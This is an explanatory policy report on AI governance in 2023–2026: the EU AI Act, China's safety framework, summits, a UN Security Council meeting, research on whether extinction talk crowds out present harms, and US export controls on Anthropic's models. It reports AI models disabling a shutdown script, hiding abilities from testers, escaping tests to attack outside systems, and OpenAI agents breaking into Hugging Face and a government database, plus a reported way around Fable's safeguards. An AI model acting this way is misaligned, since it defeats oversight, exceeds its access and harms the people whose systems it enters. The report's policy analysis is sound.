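Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. The AI Act, which the EU adopted the following year, uses the much broader concept of "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task). The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition would cover a model that could help cause human extinction, and might also cover one that discriminated against job applicants across Europe.

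The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

A Code of Practice, written for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and attempts to gain power among its possible sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter,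 and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still show that it complies with the Act, but by other means.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the $1 million that California can impose for a first violation.

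The EU AI Act is the strongest binding law that any government has made against loss of control over AI, but it has large gaps. Companies mostly decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, as they do in their own safety frameworks. The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes. It also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it does little to constrain models that American laboratories keep for their own research. Many of the laboratories' own staff think the worst danger lies in those internal models. The Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on safety.

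The Commission seems to know that its own law cannot reach far enough. Constantin reported that it called for global rules in September 2026, ahead of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping and in the same week that AI lab employees warned about extinction.

### China's fear of AI and its fear of American AI

Chinese officials have described a machine takeover more explicitly than most Western ones. In September 2024 a standards committee under China's internet regulator published an AI safety framework. It did not rule out future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself, developing self-awareness and competing with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the aim was to guard against a loss of control that threatened human survival, The Straits Times reported.

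The Chinese standards committee TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. The framework says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether it will develop in ways they can't foresee or control. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test to attack real outside systems. It calls for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development" and for research into rules for catastrophic risks. Much of this is similar to Amodei's essay, although Amodei and others have cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down much.

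The framework is guidance, carries no penalties and makes promoting innovation the "first priority". In May 2026 the internet regulator issued more specific guidelines for AI agents. These require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leave the final decision over an agent's actions to its user. China does not publish what it spends on such work, so outsiders can't compare its spending or staffing with Britain's.

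Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, expressed a different fear in an article published on 13 September. He wrote that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours cheaply, that foreign intelligence agencies were using it to collect Chinese secrets, and that AI was making cyberattacks easier, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, Geo News reported. In all these examples, the danger comes from people using AI against China, and the AI does what they intend.

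The two fears call for different policies. A government that fears American AI has a reason to build its own as fast as it can, and Chen asked for more research into computing chips and software. If it fears AI itself, it has a reason to cooperate with Washington, because a Chinese model that escaped its makers' control would endanger China too. Chinese policy reflects both fears. The committee's list of AI risks includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, and the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic.

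China's enthusiasm for open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with fear of losing control. The committee admits that users can remove such a model's safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. If Beijing restricted the release of its best models for this reason, that would be much stronger evidence of fear than the three editions of the framework, because it would mean giving up a commercial advantage over American companies.

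### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", but Trump told his followers in September that Xi had announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". After Trump asked for AI to be left "exactly where it is", Gold (2026) also contrasted the two leaders in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

After the US–China summit that month, the United States nevertheless announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls this a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Such a channel could be useful even to people who don't believe AI could cause extinction. If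 an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and American officials would want a quick way to explain.

Most of what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen in November is known from what people said afterwards. Trump gave no details of his "joint guardrails". China's account included Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control, according to Thorbecke. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no such agreement appears in the written statements released after the talks.

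In November 2024 the White House published an agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to all military decisions, and putting it in writing would have been an advance. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to it, and they may not mean the same thing by "involved". The word could cover a soldier who approves a list of targets in seconds because a computer recommends them. None of the Shenzhen statements limits how capable an AI either country may build.

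### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

Governments kept meeting after Bletchley, but they soon had less to say about catastrophe.

| Gathering | Who signed or endorsed the text | What it contains on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or not |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies | Companies will publish thresholds for intolerable risk and keep below them |
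| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | A general wish for safe and trustworthy AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | A general wish for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

The French hosts dropped "safety" from the name of the 2025 meeting and called it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the final statement was mostly about access, jobs and energy use. Britain refused to sign the statement, partly because it thought the text said too little about national security. The United States also refused, though Vice President Vance's speech at the summit suggests it did not do so because the text said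 too little about AI's dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

India named its own meeting the AI Impact Summit and gave most of the attention to development. The Indian government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 help to explain why. They concluded that existing laws could handle most of AI's harms and that India did not yet need a separate AI law. Other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". The guidelines list loss of control as a risk, but they call for India to judge risks by evidence of real harm to Indians, and they raise concerns about deepfakes of women, discrimination and the safety of children.

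India also has no company at the frontier, so it cannot slow frontier development by itself. But it could lose a great deal if useful AI were late to reach places with few doctors or teachers. An Indian minister could believe everything in the Bletchley Declaration and still spend any additional money on something else. Spending is therefore an imperfect measure of how seriously a government takes a danger, since a government may spend little because it can do little about the danger.

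The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 did more than either summit to put safety back on the agenda. Macron's own summit had sidelined safety, but France arranged a Security Council meeting on it in September, and on 9 November he launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

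The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and in that respect it is weaker than the promises the companies made in Seoul, which Google and Meta did sign. The words "where appropriate" also let a company decide that outside testing is not appropriate. Sharing alerts could still do some good. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents were involved in an incident in May 2026 at RubyGems, a library of free software. If OpenAI had understood in May what its agents had done and told other companies, Hugging Face might have been better prepared in July.

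### The UN Security Council and Guterres's deadline

The UN Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, while Britain held the presidency. China said then that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that the United States arranged a second formal meeting in December 2024 and that South Korea planned another for September 2025. At the September meeting, David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, warned of a coming flood of "super-powerful AI" and recommended resilience, according to the United Nations.

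On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the danger of losing control of it. Amodei told the ambassadors that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and creating ways for states to check what frontier models can do. Sam Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could align and monitor them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both proposals.

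Yoshua Bengio criticised the companies more sharply. He said they admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their claim that competition forces them to continue: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He called for licensing frontier AI, which Altman had also wanted in 2023 but later opposed.

France argued that the Council should take up the subject because AI spreads dual-use expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. Its foreign minister wanted AI's capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Russia agreed that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each country to decide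 how. China favours a UN-led framework, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026). Beijing risks little by supporting such a framework while Washington is sure to refuse it.

The meeting was a non-binding briefing. A binding Security Council resolution would need the consent of all five permanent members, including the United States. Smaller countries have no veto, but they have started to encounter the problem directly. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

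AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's General Assembly debate. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Many speakers were concerned about fair access to the technology as well as control of it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality. Moyo (2026) reported in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* that Guterres told the Assembly the central threat was the lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology itself.

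On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He described the framework to the Security Council the next day. Countries would agree on minimum standards for frontier AI and common methods of checking its risks, with independent oversight. They would also hold AI companies to account, as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the first dangers he discussed were AI in warfare, including any role in controlling nuclear weapons, and the spread of falsehoods.

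Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the framework for nearly all of that year. His earlier deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons is also a reason for doubt. In 2023 he asked governments to conclude the treaty by 2026, and in his 24 November speech he was still urging them to start negotiating it.

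## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

António Guterres began his appeal for global rules with present dangers, but critics of the extinction warning doubt that most politicians can attend to both those dangers and extinction. Their claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms holds only if attention, money or legislators' time is limited, and if that talk uses up some that would otherwise have gone to present harms. Evidence that politicians talk about extinction isn't enough to show this, because they might otherwise have talked about an unrelated subject such as tax.

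*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions each one. In one version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, which distract from real harms. But ChatGPT could have increased investment by itself, and that investment could have made people more worried about extinction. Hype and extinction talk would then rise together even if the talk caused none of the hype.

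If warnings about extinction distract the public from present harms, people who have just heard one would care less about those harms. If they distract the press, stories about extinction would replace stories about fraud or discrimination. If they distract lawmakers, bills on present harms would stall while bills on catastrophic risks advanced.

### What happened when people read about extinction

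The public is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can decide who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

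The table shows how reading about extinction changed those ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of tests. The adjustment is important because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three would look significant by luck alone (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

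| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
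| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction talk distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a little under 5 per cent of the width of the scale. The adjusted p-value only just misses the usual threshold, which is not enough reason to dismiss the result, but the fall also did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June estimate was +0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that interval.

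Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to prove right the people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes her announcement of the results, in which she called their fears "sci-fi doom".

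The experiments have limits, though. Reading five headlines is different from living through years of coverage, and the control group had already seen some of that coverage. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, but they tested the distraction claim on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly concludes that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Nobody seems to have closely replicated the experiments, and opinion may have changed since 2024.

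### What the press covered

Editors have to choose which AI risks to cover, and until late 2024 they mostly chose present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) identified 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk from AI in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6 per cent covered societal harms such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal and rights problems such as discrimination and lost privacy. Only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks, a category that included loss of control as well as extinction.

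Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on a present harm, present harms would have lost only about 7 per cent of this coverage. That is a rough upper limit on crowding out, because a count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20. Allaham and his co-authors also used a language model to sort the harms, and in a check it put about 15 per cent of them in a plainly wrong category. Critics can still point out that existential risk received nearly four times as many articles as AI's environmental damage, which made up 1.86 per cent of the coverage.

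Showing displacement would also require evidence of a change over time. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of public debate in Sweden, found that short-term risks received more emphasis after the release of ChatGPT and that long-term risks hardly appeared. But these studies all end before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. The proportions were probably very different for at least a few weeks.

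### What legislators talk about

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches on AI and work became more common in the same years that extinction became a political subject, although they were still less than 1 per cent of the total in 2026.

Chueri and Törnberg also recorded what the speakers wanted to do. Investment and faster adoption made up 55.2 per cent of the responses speakers mentioned, regulation or restriction 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent and compensation for workers only 2.3 per cent. Someone who loses a job to AI has reason to feel neglected, but mainly because politicians are enthusiastic about AI. Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so their figures can't rule out that the subject also drew some attention away from workers.

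In the US Congress, too, present harms may have been neglected for reasons other than talk of extinction. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) reports that the race with China was by then the dominant concern about AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, including the one at which Sam Altman asked for licences. Two of the six were about journalism and election deepfakes, so present harms were on the agenda. But the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that they made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. If she is right, people harmed by AI had little chance to testify because companies filled most of the witness places.

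Some legislators work on both concerns. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored a bill that would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deployment, according to Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*. Hawley also sponsored the GUARD Act, on chatbots and age verification, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously, according to the law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). When a House subcommittee met to discuss AI in April 2026, its members' worries ranged from pornographic deepfakes to the end of humanity (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

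### What legislatures passed

American states have the longest record of AI laws, and far more of those laws address present harms than catastrophe. State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, according to the tracking company MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

| Subject of state laws | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
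| All AI laws | 144 or 159, depending on the tracker | 109 |
| Deepfakes | 67 | No comparable count |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 2 | 1 bill passed, in Illinois |
| Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination | 0 | Colorado weakened its 2024 law |

MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives the lower total for 2025 and the deepfake count. New York University's Center on Technology Policy gives the higher total in its *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 figures come from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Using MultiState's total, deepfakes account for 47 per cent of the laws passed in 2025 and frontier safety for 1.4 per cent.

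Trackers disagree because they define an AI law differently, but a narrower definition gives similar results. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) followed only the 210 bills most likely to affect private companies in 2025. It filed 5.4 per cent under AI safety and 2.9 per cent under frontier models, compared with 11.7 per cent under high-risk automated decisions, 9.6 per cent under employment and 8.8 per cent under health.

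Chatbots became the most common subject of state AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Legislators in 34 states introduced nearly 100 bills on them. The resulting laws typically require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, protect minors and respond properly to a user in crisis, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

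California passed laws on both subjects in one session. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier safety law, and two weeks later signed SB 243, a companion-chatbot law, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on each subject, the children's bill that year and the frontier bill the year before.

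Congress has passed a law on a present harm from AI but none on catastrophic risk. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. *From Proposal to Passage* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's list of laws that affect private AI developers and the businesses that use their systems, includes no other federal law from 2023 to 2025. In January 2026 the Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

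House floor time was scarce in September 2026, yet the Speaker planned to use some of it for the data-centre bill that Solender reported, while no safety bill had a date. If talk of extinction were crowding out present harms, we would expect the opposite. But this is only one decision, and Republican leaders may have made it before anyone had heard of Coxon.

### The harm that did lose ground

The best evidence that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms is the failure of efforts to pass and keep laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru helped to document. Legislators introduced dozens of comprehensive bills in 2025 and passed none. In May 2026 Colorado repealed its pioneering law before it took effect, replacing it with one that relies on notice and disclosure and drops the duty of care and impact assessments. Frontier safety laws were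 advancing at the same time, which is consistent with the claim.

But the decline has better explanations. Babwah Brennen and colleagues attribute it partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law, and a court paused enforcement. Virginia's governor vetoed a discrimination bill in 2025. Neither state had passed a frontier safety law that might have used up legislators' effort.

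Federal pressure may also explain which subjects the states turned to instead. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws named child safety and data centres among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states. Both then received a great deal of legislation, though Babwah Brennen cautions that both would probably have attracted attention anyway.

### What the counts leave out

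Counting laws gives SB 53 the same weight as a one-page deepfake law, although SB 53 surely took far more work. Staff time is limited in Congress, and one senior Democrat wanted a select committee on AI to save staff time. If staff spent the autumn of 2026 on catastrophic risk, they had less time for some other subject, and a count of laws would not show which one.

It is just as hard to tell whether funding for existential risk has displaced funding for research on present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk. That is a very large sum for the field, but it took money from research on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have paid for such research, and a donor who wants to prevent extinction might instead have funded work on pandemics.

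The choice was clearer in Britain, where ministers told the AI Security Institute not to work on bias. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the House of Commons that the institute's checks had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute could have spent some of its budget on such images. But a minister told the House that the government had taken new powers over chatbots and illegal content, so Britain was dealing with that harm by other means.

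Catastrophic risk dominated the agenda at the international AI summits for less than two years, from Bletchley Park until Paris. To settle whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, researchers would have to compare grants, staff hours and meeting agendas by subject before and after the May 2023 warning, and estimate what would have happened without it.

### Whether alarm helps other causes

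Fear of extinction might instead make people want more regulation of every kind. In the February experiment, reading about extinction slightly increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harms, although the later evidence was weaker. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also found that people who fear uncontrollable AI tend to worry more about misinformation and too little regulation. This correlation may simply reflect that anxious people worry about all of these things.

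Americans were wary of AI well before September 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was 50 per cent in June 2025. The statement on extinction appeared during that rise, but so did GPT-4 and extensive news coverage of ChatGPT. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the statement, 61 per cent said AI could threaten civilisation. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a Bentley University-Gallup survey in which more people thought AI harmful than beneficial, and most had little trust in businesses to use it responsibly.

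These polls give only a baseline. Measuring the effect of the September warnings would have required asking the same people about extinction, present harms and regulation in the summer and again in the autumn. The midterm campaign, a crude substitute for such a poll, focused on jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots, which suggests that two months of talk about extinction had not driven those subjects out of politics.

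It is also unclear whether extinction is a good recruiting message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't picture themselves in a story about the end of humanity. If so, talk of extinction does little to help other campaigns, but also draws little attention away from them. However, Coxon's post, ten months after they wrote, clearly held people's attention for a while.

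### Rules that serve both

Legislators can avoid some of the competition by writing rules that cover both kinds of harm:

- **Incident reporting.** A public record of AI failures would help people who study discrimination as well as those who fear loss of control. But California's duty covers only critical safety incidents at frontier developers, so a hiring program that rejected older applicants would fall outside it.
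- **Independent audits.** Illinois will require them for frontier developers. In 2026 New York's Senate passed a bill, S 1169, that would require them for high-risk systems and targets discrimination. The two kinds of audit need different tests, but similar rules on access and conflicts of interest.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Connecticut took this part of the New York and California model without the rest. An employee may know about a hidden bias or a hidden escape, and in either case needs to be able to report it without losing their job.
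- **Liability.** A California law of 2025, AB 316, stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously (MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025)). This answers the critics who say that talk of wilful machines lets companies escape blame, and it would apply equally to an agent that had slipped its operators' control.

Congress could still prove the critics right by overriding state laws. Most of the laws that the House draft of June 2026 would have suspended concern present harms. If companies accepted federal rules on weapons and cyberattacks in return for such a broad suspension, fear of catastrophe would have helped to remove protections against deepfakes and dangerous chatbots. The Senate negotiators had a narrower exchange in mind, so the effect on present harms depends largely on how broadly Congress words the clause overriding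 state laws.

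## What follows in law from treating AI as dual-use

Senators have been negotiating a federal rule that would let officials block a dangerous model. In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked two models without such a rule, using export control, the law that governs dual-use goods. Treating AI as dual-use let officials act within a day. But export law is mainly meant to keep things from foreigners, whereas a model that its makers can't control would threaten everyone. Export law also gives officials little power over models that anyone can download.

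### How export control works

A pressure gauge good enough for a chip factory is also good enough for a uranium enrichment plant. The United States controls the export of such gauges rather than banning them. The Commerce Department puts them on a control list with a technical description, and an exporter checks whether they need a licence for the country in question. Officials then look at who will use the gauge and for what purpose. They will probably grant a licence for a sale to a German chip maker but refuse one for a sale to a trading company with no factory. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can face a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

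The law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California gives controlled designs to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, this counts as a "deemed export" to China. Commerce can also bypass the list by privately informing a company that it now needs a licence. It has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

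Until June 2026 the US government had never enforced export controls on an AI model. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### What counted as a dual-use model

President Biden had already used the term inside the United States in October 2023, in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through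 deception. The last goes beyond the usual meaning of dual-use, because the danger comes from the model itself rather than from the person using it. A model with safeguards still met the definition, presumably because safeguards can fail.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used computing power as a provisional substitute. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that:

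10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A company with 30,000 of these chips would need about 96 days. The chips would cost about $900 million at roughly $30,000 each, so the rule did not affect universities and small firms.

It also spared nearly everyone else. No publicly known model had crossed the threshold when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released V3, a strong model that anyone could download. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

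6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the computation set as the threshold, so the rule would not have covered the model even if an American company had developed it. Counting training operations also leaves out the gains from letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 classifies models by capability instead. According to its text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". This should catch an efficient model that a computing threshold would miss. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the tests cover only a model's cyber capabilities, which leaves out the two dangers in Biden's definition other than hacking.

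### What happened in June 2026

Anthropic had offered its new model to selected organisations as Mythos 5 and to everyone as Fable 5, which had more safeguards. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's security researchers then reportedly found a way around them, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also makes its own AI models.

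On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter requiring it to have a licence before giving either model to anyone, anywhere in the world, who was not an American citizen or permanent resident. This applied to its own employees too. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The two sides disagreed about how bad the flaw was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, known bugs, which other public models could find without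 any trick. Six weeks later, Rasser still couldn't tell whether any third party had checked Amazon's findings.

On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos for more than 100 "trusted partners", all American companies and agencies. The same day, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but officials asked it to start smaller. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making such a process "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

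Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company fails to do so, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but it had thus shaken customers' confidence in a leading American product. Officials clearly took hacking seriously, but their remedy was poorly suited to the danger, because the letter would have let Anthropic keep selling Fable to any American, including one planning an attack.

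It is doubtful that Commerce had this power. One of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but Commerce applied the controls to foreigners from every country. Someone who uses Fable over the internet also receives only the model's answers, not the model itself. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

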